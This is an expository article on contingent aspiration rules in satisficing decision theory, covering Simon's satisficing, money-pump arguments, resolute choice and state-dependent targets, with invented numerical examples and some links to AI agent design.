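# Aspiration rules chosen in advance: letting a "good enough" threshold depend on the evidence

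## What a contingent aspiration rule is, and the problem it is meant to solve

A satisficing agent looks for an option that is good enough, whereas a maximiser looks for the best. The result that the agent counts as good enough is its aspiration level, also called its threshold or target. The agent can fix this level permanently, change it whenever a change seems sensible, or commit beforehand to a contingent rule, which is a function from the observations it might make to the aspiration level it will use after making them. For example, someone who puts a house on the market in January adopts a contingent rule by resolving to hold out for $300,000 but to accept $270,000 if no such offer has come by June. Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers have all studied such rules, though seldom under a common name and often while studying something else.

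### Three readings of "good enough"

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed the idea as a replacement for the all-knowing "economic man" of textbook theory. Full optimisation requires a chooser to attach a pay-off to every possible outcome and to rank them all, and Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. His simplification cuts the pay-off down to two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory, with the aspiration level as the boundary. A house seller might draw the line at $15,000. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that reaches the line. (The word "satisficing" came a year later, in a follow-up article, as Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs note in *Satisficing* (2022), a review of six decades of research.)

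Simon considered the objection that a rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000 even if both are satisfactory. He replied that the seller may never have both offers at the same time, and that a pay-off with a single step can be a fair approximation to the real one where extra money matters less and less.

An aspiration level can be used in other ways than taking the first option that clears it. When options are gambles, an agent may instead choose the one with the greatest chance of clearing the level. Artinger and colleagues trace an early model of this kind to Karl Borch (1968), whose decision maker minimises the probability of bankruptcy. They observe that the computation is the same as maximising the expected value of Simon's step. The level can also apply to a whole policy, meaning a complete plan that fixes what the agent does after every possible observation. A policy is then good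 enough if its expected result clears the level. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design artificial agents this way in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The user supplies a set of acceptable expected totals, and the agent must find a policy whose expected total falls inside it.

Simon drew similar distinctions from the start. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon 1953), an early draft with the same title as the paper he later published, gives three rules for a level *k*: the pay-off reaches *k* in every possible outcome; the expected pay-off reaches *k*; the probability of a pay-off below *k* stays under some small amount. These rules can disagree sharply. Suppose the level is 50 and there are three options. The first pays 49 for certain, the second pays 50 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, and the third pays 200 with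 probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. None of them guarantees 50. The second is the most likely to reach 50, but only the third reaches it on average, with an expected pay-off of 60.

### Why a frozen number fails

Suppose the aspiration level is 80, but nothing above 60 is achievable. One option yields 60 for certain and another yields 20 for certain. Neither can reach 80, so an agent that maximises its chance of reaching 80 is indifferent between them. But once the agent learns that 60 is the maximum, it will presumably settle for a lower level, such as 50 or 40, which only the first option meets. Taking the 20 is a dominated choice because it does worse than an available alternative by every standard the agent might end up using.

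The other readings work no better when the level is unreachable. An agent that waits for the first option to clear 80 waits forever. An agent that wants a policy with an expected result of 80 finds that no policy qualifies, so its criterion gives it no guidance. For repeated choices, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, formulate the standard satisficing policy as exploiting an action whose mean reward is above the level, if there is one, and otherwise picking an action at random. If no action can reach the level, an agent following this policy picks at random forever.

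How much this costs shows up in simulations by Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*. Their agent chooses again and again among eight options, each of which pays 1 or 0 with a fixed probability that the agent does not know. It values option *i* at

(*n<sub>i</sub>* / *N*) × (*r<sub>i</sub>* − *S*),

where *n<sub>i</sub>* / *N* is the option's share of all past trials, *r<sub>i</sub>* is its average reward so far and *S* is the aspiration level. If every option falls short of *S*, every value is negative, and options with few trials look best because their shortfall carries the least weight. So the agent keeps returning to options that it has good reason to think poor. With *S* frozen at 1.0, the highest reward the task can pay, regret (the accumulated gap between the best option's expected reward and that of the option chosen) climbed in a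 straight line over the run. The same agent did well with a level midway between the expected rewards of the best and second-best options, which suggests that the fault lies in the number and not in satisficing as such. But to place the level there, one must already know what the options are worth. A version that lowered *S* in the light of results also had less regret than the agent stuck at 1.0, although Shinriki and colleagues have no proof that it does so in general.

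One could try to keep the fixed threshold by adding a second criterion. Diecidue and van de Ven's model, which Artinger and colleagues review, adds to an option's expected utility a bonus for its probability of success and a penalty for its probability of failure. This removes the indifference, because when neither option can reach 80, the bonus and penalty terms are equal and expected utility favours the 60. But the agent then becomes a plain maximiser whenever the level is out of reach, which defeats the purpose of a threshold meant to limit its ambition. Using expected value only to break ties also fails when the level is barely reachable. An agent that puts the chance of reaching 80 first would give up a certain 60 for a one-in-a-hundred chance of 80 and otherwise nothing.

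A threshold that is far too low causes a less obvious problem. Suppose the agent has fixed its threshold at 20 and then learns that results of 90 are common and easy to get. It still stops at the first 25 it finds, because the threshold doesn't change with what it learns. Whether this is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. Dima and colleagues deliberately avoid maximisation because an agent that maximises a badly specified measure often takes extreme actions that nobody intended. On that view, stopping at 25 may be just what a designer wants. But the threshold would be suitably modest only by accident, since nobody knew what results were possible when 20 was chosen.

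The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *Satisficing and substantive values*, distinguishes two kinds of satisficing. In absolute-level satisficing, an outcome is good enough if it lies above a set threshold of goodness. In comparative satisficing, the threshold lies a moderate distance below the best result within the agent's power. A comparative threshold depends on feasibility (which results some available policy could bring about), which an agent usually has to learn about from evidence.

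### From a number to a function

Simon suggested that people's aspiration levels rise when they find satisfactory options easily and fall when they have trouble finding them. He called this principle vague and remarked that one could define it formally in a number of ways. If the principle stays vague, the agent revises its level without a rule, holding whatever level seems right at the time. A contingent rule is one of the formal versions, with the further condition that the agent chooses it before seeing the evidence. If *O* is the set of possible observations, the rule is a function *r* that assigns a level *r*(*o*) to each *o* in *O*. A fixed level is the special case in which *r* assigns the same level to every observation.

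Simon's appendix describes a house seller of each kind. One knows the probability of every offer on every future day, so she can compute an acceptance price for each day before the first offer arrives. She works backwards from a final day on which the house is sure to sell, setting each day's price equal to what she can expect to get by waiting. Her schedule is a very simple contingent rule, because the only observation it uses is that the house remains unsold. The other seller doesn't know these probabilities. He starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it intuitively as he sees offers, until he accepts one.

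A rule can be less demanding than the first seller's. Artinger and Gigerenzer studied used-car dealers and found that nearly all start with a high price and lower it at fixed intervals, usually by a predetermined margin, until the car sells. In finance, Brown and Sim's *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions* allows an investor's aspiration level to be either a fixed target or a competing benchmark. An investor who commits to matching a share index has a target that changes every day with the index, not at her discretion.

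The standard worry about revising the threshold whenever revision looks reasonable is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves it with what it had and less money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each trade to a computer he prefers. He starts with C and a hundred dollars, makes three trades, and ends with C and ninety-seven dollars. Alex's preferences are cyclic at a single moment, but an agent may go through a similar cycle of trades over time if someone else can raise and lower its threshold. Committing to a rule lets the agent inspect the whole pattern of thresholds before trading starts, but it doesn't by itself prevent the problem, because a badly chosen rule could make the threshold depend on the other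 trader's moves.

### A target of 50, split into 60 and 40

The following example is also invented. The world is either rich or poor, with equal probability, and the agent will find out which before it acts. The agent can bring about any result from 0 to 100 in the rich state and any result from 0 to 40 in the poor state. It aspires to an expected result of 50, which is feasible because the expected results it can achieve range from 0 to 70.

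Now suppose the agent applies the 50 to each state separately. In the poor state it is back in the predicament of the frozen 80: nothing clears the level, and if the agent maximises its chance of success it has no reason to prefer 40 to 10. Even if it happens to take the 40, and gets exactly 50 in the rich state, its average is 45. The contingent rule "60 if rich, 40 if poor" does what the single number cannot. Both levels are feasible where they apply, and

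½ × 60 + ½ × 40 = 50.

Dima and colleagues impose the same kind of averaging condition each time their agent passes an aspiration on to the states that might come next. The overall target does not determine how to divide it, since levels of 70 and 30 also average 50, as do 100 and 0. The 60/40 split is the feasible one that keeps the two levels closest together.

Whether the agent succeeds depends on when its plan is judged. Ex ante, before the state is revealed, the plan meets its target exactly. Ex post, if the state turns out to be poor, a result of 40 looks like a failure to anyone who still has 50 in mind. The rich state is more awkward because the agent itself may have second thoughts. It wanted 50 and can easily get it, but the rule requires 60. If it stops at 50, the average over both states drops to 45 and the plan fails. The agent then lacks dynamic consistency, which means still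 wanting, at each later step, to do what the original plan prescribes. People who mean to save for retirement but spend each contribution when it falls due have the same problem.

### What to ask of a rule

Four questions bear on whether a particular contingent rule is a good one.

1. Does it prevent exploitation? The money pump is the plainest test, and choosing dominated options is a related failure that needs no trader.
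2. Does the agent still respond to learning? A constant level offers no movement for a trader to exploit, but it also shuts out everything the agent discovers about what is achievable.
3. Will the agent want to follow the rule later? In the rich state above it may not. It then needs some reason to carry on, or a way of reasoning that goes on judging policies from the ex ante standpoint, which decision theorists call updateless.
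4. Does its ambition stay limited? An expected result of *at least* 50 puts no ceiling on anything, since a policy that maximises the result and averages 70 satisfies it too. The agents of Dima and colleagues can have an upper bound on the acceptable expected total as well as a lower one, and with an upper bound of, say, 55 the maximising policy no longer qualifies.

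## A trader who profits from a moving aspiration level

*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that outsiders who can predict how an agent's preferences will change may be able to sell the agent something now and take it back later at a profit. An aspiration level that changes with new evidence gives a trader this opportunity. The example below is again invented.

### Ten swaps

Asset S pays 50 for certain. Asset R pays 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The agent starts with R and maximises the chance that its payoff, minus all fees paid, is at or above its aspiration level. A trader charges a fee of 1 to swap either asset for the other.

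The agent's level starts at 40. R reaches 40 with probability 0.4, whereas S guarantees 49 after the fee, so the agent pays to swap R for S. Then a notice goes up that 90 is on offer elsewhere. The agent can't get it, and the notice contains no information about S or R, but it raises the agent's level to 80. S can't reach 80 and R still can with probability 0.4, so the agent pays to swap back. Then the notice comes down, the level returns to 40, and the cycle repeats.

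| Round | Level | Swap on offer | Chance if it refuses | Chance if it accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | R for S | 0.4 | 1 (S leaves 49) | 1 |
| 1 | 80 | S for R | 0 | 0.4 (R leaves 98 if it pays) | 2 |
| 5 | 40 | R for S | 0.4 | 1 (S leaves 41) | 9 |
| 5 | 80 | S for R | 0 | 0.4 (R leaves 90 if it pays) | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | R for S | 0.4 | 0 (S leaves 39) | 10 (it refuses) |

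After five rounds the agent holds R again and is 10 poorer. It stops only because it adds up its fees. If it ignored past fees and compared 49 with 40 every time, it would keep swapping until its money ran out. A greedier trader could take 20 in a single round by charging 10 per swap. The first swap leaves the agent exactly 40 from S, and the second leaves it 80 from R if R pays out.

The agent's preferences are consistent at any one moment. It prefers S at level 40 and R at level 80, whereas the preferences of Alex, the computer buyer, are cyclic at a single moment. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of such arguments, assumes that preferences stay fixed throughout the trading and sees nothing irrational in changing them as such. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* offers a closer parallel, in which a husband and wife own their assets jointly but can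 trade separately. The wife prefers *y* to *x* and *x* to *z*, while her husband prefers *z* to *y*. A trader can charge the wife to move from *x* to *y*, the husband to move from *y* to *z*, and the wife again to return to *x*, although neither has cyclic preferences. The agent at level 40 and the agent at level 80 likewise trade with the same assets.

A trader can't always profit from changing preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) proves that, under some regularity conditions, a sequence of improvements cannot bring a person back to where they started if their preferences are "adaptive", meaning roughly that they shift in favour of what the person already has. The notices have the opposite effect, since each change of level shifts the agent's preferences away from the asset it is holding.

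### What the agent would give away for nothing

Judged by the aspiration level alone, ending up with R less 10 is no worse than ending up with R. It pays 90 with probability 0.4, so it clears both 40 and 80 exactly as often as R does. An agent that cares only about clearing its level would therefore have given away the 10 for nothing. At level 40, it would give away 10 if it held S and 60 if it held R, because 100 less 60 still clears the level and the agent doesn't care how far it falls short when R pays nothing.

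Gustafsson accepts that losing money is not irrational for an agent with no preference for more of it. Whoever owns the money will mind the loss more than the agent does. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, notices a related gap in the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou's account of rational choice, which sorts options into categories such as "poor", "okay" and "great" and asks an agent not to end up in a needlessly low one. If every option is great, including the one that leaves the agent with less money, the categories give no grounds for objecting to being money-pumped. Andreou adds a principle against ending up with an option that is worse than another in one respect and otherwise identical.

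The equivalent repair here, breaking ties in favour of more money, does not stop the money pump. It makes the agent refuse to make gifts and count R less 10 as worse than R, but no swap in the table involves a tie. Each swap raises the chance of clearing the current level, either from 0.4 to 1 or from 0 to 0.4.

The repair also makes the agent more ambitious. If its level is 40 and it is offered a certain 50 or a certain 5,000, it now takes the 5,000, so it maximises among options that are sure to clear its level. A narrower tie-break, against paying any fee that doesn't raise the chance of clearing the level, would prevent the gifts without making the agent want more money. From here on, though, we assume that the agent prefers more money when the chances are equal.

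### One rule, applied in two ways

Suppose the agent commits beforehand to a rule that sets the level at 80 when the notice is up and 40 when it isn't. Whether this helps depends on how the agent uses the rule.

The agent might use the rule as a trigger, so that whenever the trader makes an offer, it checks for the notice, looks up the level and chooses accordingly. Every swap in the table then goes through as before, because the agent has only written down in advance the pattern that the trader exploits.

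Alternatively, the agent might use the rule to judge complete histories. A history is the full record of notices up to the day the assets pay, and the level that counts is the one the rule assigns to that record. For simplicity, this level depends only on whether the notice is up on the last day. The agent compares whole policies and picks the one most likely to clear this final level.

Suppose the agent knows the schedule of notices. If the final level will be 40, it swaps once, ends with S and has a certain 49. Three swaps would also clear the level but would leave only 47. If the final level will be 80, it keeps R, since two swaps would give it the same 0.4 chance with less money. The trader, who collected 10 from the trigger agent, gets 1 from this agent in the first case and nothing in the second. For that 1, the agent raises its chance of clearing the level from 0.4 to 1.

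Suppose the agent doesn't know the schedule and assigns probability *q* to the final level being 80. S clears the final level with probability 1 − *q*, and R clears it with probability 0.4 at either level. An agent that has to make a final choice today therefore swaps if *q* is below 0.6. If the offer stays open until the last day, the agent does better to wait. Today's notice is still useful, but only as evidence about whether there will be one on the last day.

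### Does it help to look ahead?

A trigger agent might protect itself more simply, by anticipating what it will do. The table shows the swaps made by a myopic agent, which treats each offer as if it were the last. A naive agent, which chooses the best plan by its present standard without considering whether it will follow through, does no better. At level 40 it plans to get S and keep it, but it abandons this plan as soon as the notice goes up.

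A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, which means it reasons backwards from the end. Suppose there is one round with two offers, and the agent knows about both. It can predict that it will swap back to R when the level is 80, so accepting S now would leave it with R less 2, while refusing would leave it with R. The chance of reaching 40 is the same either way, so it refuses and keeps its money.

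Philosophers long thought that foresight protected Alex too. He starts with computer C and is offered trades to B, then A, then back to C, each for a computer he prefers to the one he has. He foresees that if he had A, he would accept the last trade, so buying A would leave him with C and three dollars less. He would rather keep B, so he stops after one trade.

Rabinowicz found that the trader can get round this defence by repeating any offer that Alex refuses. Suppose there will be three offers whatever Alex does. He will accept the last one, because it gets him a computer he prefers and nothing follows. At the second offer, he knows that another trade is coming, so accepting means one more trade in total than refusing. Because his preferences form a cycle, one more trade always leaves him with a computer he prefers, so he accepts. The same reasoning applies to the first offer. He ends with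 C and ninety-seven dollars, even though he foresaw every trade. Rabinowicz proves by induction that this works for a cycle of any length and any number of rounds.

The proof assumes that Alex would keep trusting his own future rationality even after making an irrational move, and critics of backward induction find this implausible. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the assumption with a pump in which every move that backward induction recommends also ends the trading. Suppose Alex has A. The trader first offers to stop if Alex pays a little to keep A. If he declines, he can swap A for B and stop, and if he declines that too, he can swap A for C. He would take C at the last offer. Knowing this, he would take B at the middle offer, because he prefers B to C. So at the start he expects to end up with B if he doesn't pay. He prefers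 A with slightly less money to B, so he pays to keep a computer he could have kept for free by declining every offer.

Repeating refused offers doesn't work on the agent with S and R. Its preferences at level 80 don't run in a circle, so once it has R it has no reason to trade again. Charging it in advance does work. Let the agent start with S at level 40. There is a one-in-ten chance that the notice will go up tomorrow and stay up, in which case the trader will offer R for S at a fee of 1. If the agent does nothing today, it will finish with S with probability 0.9 and otherwise with R, so its chance of reaching 40 is

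0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94.

The trader offers to stay away tomorrow for a payment of 5. The sophisticated trigger agent would then be certain to have 45, which is above 40. It pays, although it could have had the full 50 by refusing both offers.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, give a general proof of this kind. It concerns people who care whether the evidence behind a bet is clear or ambiguous, but half of the argument applies more widely. Suppose an agent prefers *X* to *Y* but foresees that it will no longer prefer *X* once it learns the answer to some question, whatever the answer is. If it reasons backwards, it will pay a small penalty today to avoid being offered *Y* later. If it is myopic or naive, it will pay to get *X* and then give *X* up for *Y*, as the agent in the table does with S and R. The general proof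 needs a reversal on either answer because it assumes so little about the agent. The agent with S and R pays even though a reversal is unlikely, because no amount of money above its aspiration level can make up for a small drop in the probability of reaching that level.

The proof also assumes that an agent who prefers one option to another would accept some small enough penalty to get it. This assumption fails when the preferred option only just meets the agent's aspiration level. After five rounds of the original pump, the agent would gladly accept a free swap to S, which would leave it with exactly 40. But it won't pay any fee for the swap, however small, because it would then end up below 40, so the trader gets nothing in round six.

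Even if a pump works against an agent with foresight, Rabinowicz denies that this exploitability is enough to show irrationality, because one must also ask whether the agent's attitudes have good grounds. His example is a person who expects to be brainwashed into doubting something true. She is right not to defer to her future opinion, though a clever bookmaker can turn the disagreement into a sure loss for her. The agent with S and R does badly by this test, because a notice about money it can't get is a poor reason to change its mind about which of two assets to hold. A notice that revealed something about what the agent could achieve would be a better reason.

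### The dispute over resolute choice

Another defence, resolute choice, leaves the trigger in place and relies on willpower. The agent carries out a plan because it made that plan, even when it would now choose otherwise. The philosopher Edward McClennen, the main advocate of resolute choice, describes it as a cooperative arrangement between an agent's present and future selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes this passage and describes psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem with resolute choice. A resolute agent that starts with S would decide today to refuse tomorrow's offer, then refuse it, and keep the whole 50 without paying the trader to stay away.

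Gustafsson asks what exactly would happen tomorrow, when the level is 80 and the agent prefers R. He distinguishes six answers and rejects them all.

The agent might keep S while still preferring R. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against one's all-things-considered preference at the moment of choice. The plan made sense because it served the agent's ends, and by tomorrow's standard it no longer does. Alternatively, adopting the plan might change the agent's preference, so that it prefers S even at level 80. The agent then avoids exploitation by giving up the preferences that made it exploitable, which supports the money-pump argument.

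The plan might instead make swapping impossible. *Anthropic decision theory* mentions several real devices that do this, such as leaving money in escrow or making a public commitment. Gustafsson replies that the original problem didn't include the option to bind oneself, and that if binding is expensive enough, the agent faces the same problem again. The 5 paid to keep the trader away is the price of such a device.

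In two further versions, the agent values sticking to its plan. The first treats this value as a separate, second-order preference. Gustafsson objects that it belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences, which should already cover everything the agent cares about. The second treats it as an ordinary preference, so that the agent prefers "S, having kept to the plan" to "R, having abandoned it". Gustafsson asks why the agent should care tomorrow about a plan whose reasons no longer apply. He raises the same objection to a preference for not having been pumped, since money that cannot be recovered is a sunk cost.

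In the last version, the agent follows its plan only as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. This doesn't help at level 80, where the agent strictly prefers R. It might help when the agent has no clear preference, but Gustafsson objects in an internet forum reply that even then, an option the agent could have taken earlier should not matter to the present choice.

Most of these objections draw on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that how rational an option is depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on parts of the decision problem it has left behind. The essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this principle. On the updateless view it defends, an agent chooses for its counterparts in branches that did not happen as well as for itself, so the unrealised parts of the problem still count. Gustafsson answers critics that his book doesn't merely assume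 separability, because its case against the six versions of resolute choice is meant as a defence of the principle.

Other defenders of resoluteness, including McClennen and David Gauthier, evaluate ways of deliberating rather than single actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a rational agent acts on whichever way of deliberating serves it best overall, even when a particular action serves it badly. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next afternoon. You will have the money before it is time to drink, but on this view you should drink the toxin anyway, which many people find hard to accept.

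Thoma shows how one could evaluate a whole series of choices using only the agent's preferences. An option is "covered" if another option is preferred to it and to everything it is preferred to. In an ordinary money pump, what the agent started with covers the same thing with less money, so a rule against ending a series with a covered option forbids being pumped. To follow the rule, the agent must choose against its preference at some steps. One must also give up time-slice rationality, the view that rationality makes demands only on an agent at a single time. But the rule is designed for an agent with one stable set of preferences, and the trigger agent would still have to decide whether to apply it with its preferences at level 40 or at level 80.

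The same question arises under Michael Bratman's test, which resolves it. According to the encyclopedia's summary, he asks planners to consider how they will see matters at the end of the plan. An agent that ends at level 40 with R will regret having left S, while one that ends at level 80 with S will regret having kept it. Which plan the agent should have followed therefore depends on its final level, as it does for the agent that judges whole histories.

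Rabinowicz takes a middle position. He denies that adopting a plan merely adds an option at the start, since a resolute agent must still decide at every step whether to continue. But he regards resoluteness as an ability that people have to different degrees and can train, not a requirement of rationality. In his view, an agent should choose the best of the plans it expects to carry out. A designer could in principle give an artificial agent as much of this ability as the task needs, but that wouldn't answer Gustafsson's question about why the agent, at level 80, should want to use it.

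### A standard that leaves nothing to resist

The agent that judges whole histories has an answer to this question, because it never wants to deviate in the first place. Write *r*(*h*) for the level that the rule assigns to history *h*, and suppose the agent's trades don't affect the notices. The agent scores a policy by

Σ<sub>*h*</sub> P(*h*) × P(result ≥ *r*(*h*) given *h* and the policy).

When the agent sees a notice, it drops the histories that are no longer possible and compares continuations by the same sum over those that remain. If another continuation now scored higher than the planned one, substituting it into the original plan would have raised the original total, so the plan would not have been the best. The agent therefore still wants to follow its plan. It doesn't need resolve, and since the record of notices is part of each outcome, it doesn't need to reject Decision-Tree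 Separability either.

Suppose the trader asks for 5 to stay away tomorrow. Paying would guarantee that this agent keeps S, which gives it a 0.9 chance of clearing the final level, because there is a 0.1 chance that the level will be 80 and S will not clear it. If the agent doesn't pay, and swaps to R if the notice goes up, its chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. It therefore declines to pay because it wants tomorrow's offer to be available, whereas the trigger agent would pay to remove that offer.

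One drawback of this reply is that it concedes the original trigger and defends a replacement, so Gustafsson could fairly call it a victory for the money-pump argument.

It also requires the agent to treat 50 with the notice up as a different outcome from 50 without it. Gustafsson warns that we can excuse any behaviour if we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, and he would allow a distinction only where it is rational to care about the difference. The whole-history agent doesn't care about having kept to a plan or avoided a pump, so his complaints about those concerns don't apply to it. But it still needs a reason to care about the notice. That reason is easy to give if the threshold is meant to be reasonably close to the best achievable result and the notice is evidence of what is achievable. The notice in this example is about money the agent can't get, so a reason is hard to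 find, and the rule is still a bad one even though judging whole histories makes it consistent.

The agent also needs probabilities for future notices and a definite last day, but Simon proposed satisficing for choosers who can't do such calculations. An agent that trades indefinitely has no final history, and so no final level. Even with a last day, an agent's behaviour may look odd before then. If it is confident that the notice will be up at the end, it will turn down a certain 49 today, while the level is still 40, and keep a gamble that pays nothing six times out of ten.

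An agent that prefers more money only when the chances of reaching its level are equal also has a weakness that consistency doesn't remove. Suppose the final level will be 80 and the agent has R. A trader offers to replace R with a slightly better gamble, which pays 100 with probability 0.401, for a fee of 20. The agent accepts because it would still have 80 if the gamble paid. Its chance of reaching 80 rises by one in a thousand, while its expected money falls from 40 to 20.1. Gustafsson discusses preferences with this structure and finds only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument" against them, because the trader gives something in return, however little.

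The proof that the agent never wants to deviate depends on scoring each history separately, so it doesn't cover the 60/40 agent, whose target of 50 was an average over rich and poor states. A trader can also choose the final aspiration level if he can post the last notice himself, whether or not it is true.

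## A separate target for each state of the world

Inflation is a better reason for an agent to change its aspiration level than a trader's notice is. An investor who wants her savings to keep up with prices has reason to hold out for 8% when inflation is high and accept 3% when it is low, and no trader can change the inflation rate for his own benefit. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, discuss a case of this kind as part of a general theory of targets. Their agent compares all its options and picks the one most likely to meet its target, whereas Simon's house seller stops at the first option that meets the target.

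The target may be uncertain too. A government contractor often has exact specifications to meet, whereas a commercial firm has to guess what its customers require. The agent then chooses the option most likely to meet the target, which is the one with the greatest P(*X* ≥ *T*), where *X* is the option's uncertain result and *T* is the uncertain target.

### Targets and utilities

In 1954 Leonard Savage published a set of axioms for choice under uncertainty that is still the best-known standard of coherent preference. His agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. A state is a feature of the world that the agent is unsure about and cannot control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the six axioms require roughly the following.

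1. The agent can compare any two acts, and its ranking contains no cycles.
2. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which act it prefers. This is the sure-thing principle.
3. Learning which state is actual doesn't change how it ranks the outcomes. This is state neutrality.
4. Which of two events it would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
5. It is not indifferent between all acts.
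6. If it prefers one act to another, it still does after a change to either act's outcome, however drastic, in a sufficiently improbable event.

Savage proved that an agent meeting all six behaves as if it assigned a probability to each state and a utility to each outcome, then chose the act with the highest expected utility.

Nothing in the list mentions targets. But suppose the target is statistically independent of the options, so that learning how an option turned out would reveal nothing about the target. Then

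P(*X* ≥ *T*) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> P(*X* = *x* and *T* ≤ *x*) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> P(*x* ≥ *T*) P(*X* = *x*).

The second step uses independence. If we define *U*(*x*) = P(*x* ≥ *T*), the right-hand side is the expected value of *U*(*X*). The agent is maximising expected utility, where the utility of a result is the probability that it would be good enough.

The translation also works backwards. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so we can set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. A function that rises from 0 to 1 has the form of a cumulative probability distribution, and there is always a random target, independent of the options, with that distribution. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, had already found the same equivalence for lotteries, where the probabilities are given. LiCalzi (1999), in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under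 Uncertainty*, points out that nobody could therefore tell from an agent's choices which of the two procedures it was using.

The shape of the utility function depends on what the agent believes about its target. If the agent knows the target is 50, the function is Simon's single step. If the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, then *U*(*x*) = *x*/100, and the agent maximises its expected result. If low targets are more likely than high ones, the function flattens as results improve, which makes the agent averse to risk.

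### High and low inflation

Independence is too strong an assumption for the investor. It implies that a return of 6% has the same chance of being good enough whether inflation is high (state H) or low (state L). Bordley and LiCalzi therefore let her set a target *T*<sub>H</sub> for high inflation and another, *T*<sub>L</sub>, for low inflation. She scores an option by

P(*X* ≥ *T*<sub>H</sub> | H) P(H) + P(*X* ≥ *T*<sub>L</sub> | L) P(L).

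If the target is independent of the return within each state, the probability of meeting it is again an expected utility. The utility now depends on the state as well as the return: *U*(*x*, H) = P(*x* ≥ *T*<sub>H</sub> | H), and likewise for L.

Bordley and LiCalzi give no figures, so the ones here are invented. The two states are equally likely, *T*<sub>H</sub> is 8% and *T*<sub>L</sub> is 3%. A portfolio that returns 9% in H and 4% in L always succeeds. One that returns 4% in H and 9% in L succeeds only in L. Any utility function that depends only on the return gives the two portfolios the same expected utility, because each has an even chance of returning 9% or 4%.

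The investor now chooses between portfolio A, which returns 6% in both states, and portfolio B, which returns 9% in H and 2% in L. The table gives the probability of success for each plan, first with the two separate targets and then with a single target of 5% or 8%.

| Plan | Targets 8% in H, 3% in L | Target 5% | Target 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in both states | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B in both states | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
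| B in H, A in L | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A in H, B in L | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If she has to choose before she learns the state, her best chance of meeting the separate targets is 0.5. If she can choose afterwards, she takes B in H and A in L and always succeeds, so the news about inflation doubles her chance.

With a single target, the news never improves her chance of success. If the target is 5%, she can hold A throughout and be sure of meeting it, though in H she earns 2 points less than the 8% she needs. If the target is 8%, she cannot meet it in L, as with the frozen threshold in the opening section, and she takes 6% over 2% only because she prefers more money when the chances are equal. For any target up to 6%, holding A throughout succeeds as often as switching, and for any higher target, holding B throughout succeeds as often as switching.

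The separate targets do violate one of Savage's axioms, state neutrality. The investor prefers 6% in both states to 2% in both, because 6% is enough in L. If she learns that the state is H, she becomes indifferent between them, since both fall short of 8%. The sure-thing principle still holds. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, likewise cite state-dependent utilities to show that an agent can satisfy the sure-thing principle while violating state neutrality.

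The usual remedy is to describe outcomes more fully. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone likes lemonade better on hot days, so the outcome should be "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold.

Bordley and LiCalzi have a neater solution for inflation, which is to measure returns and targets in real terms. Suppose inflation is about 5.9% in H and 1% in L. Then 8% in H and 3% in L are both a real return of 2%, which can occur in either state. In real terms, the contingent rule is a fixed target, and state neutrality is restored. This works because inflation accounts for the whole difference between the two targets. Where several things change what counts as good enough, there may be no such unit, and stating a target for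 each state may be easier. Bordley and LiCalzi think people find setting separate targets easier than comparing the utility of 6% in one state with its utility in another.

### Why the plan needs no willpower

The investor scores her policies state by state, much as the agent that judged whole histories scored its policies history by history. Her choice in H affects only the term for H, and her choice in L affects only the term for L, so she can maximise each term separately. Like that agent, she never wants to deviate, because B was the best choice for H when she made the plan and still is when H arrives.

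By contrast, the agent with an average target of 50, who planned for 60 in the rich state and 40 in the poor one, violates the sure-thing principle. Suppose the poor state will yield 30. Then 70 in the rich state brings the average up to 50 and 60 doesn't, so the agent prefers 70. If the poor state will yield 40, either is enough and the agent is indifferent. Its preference in the rich state therefore depends on what it would have received in the poor one. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) treats dynamic inconsistency as a consequence of violating the sure-thing principle, and *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato, 2002) proves formal results connecting dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating.

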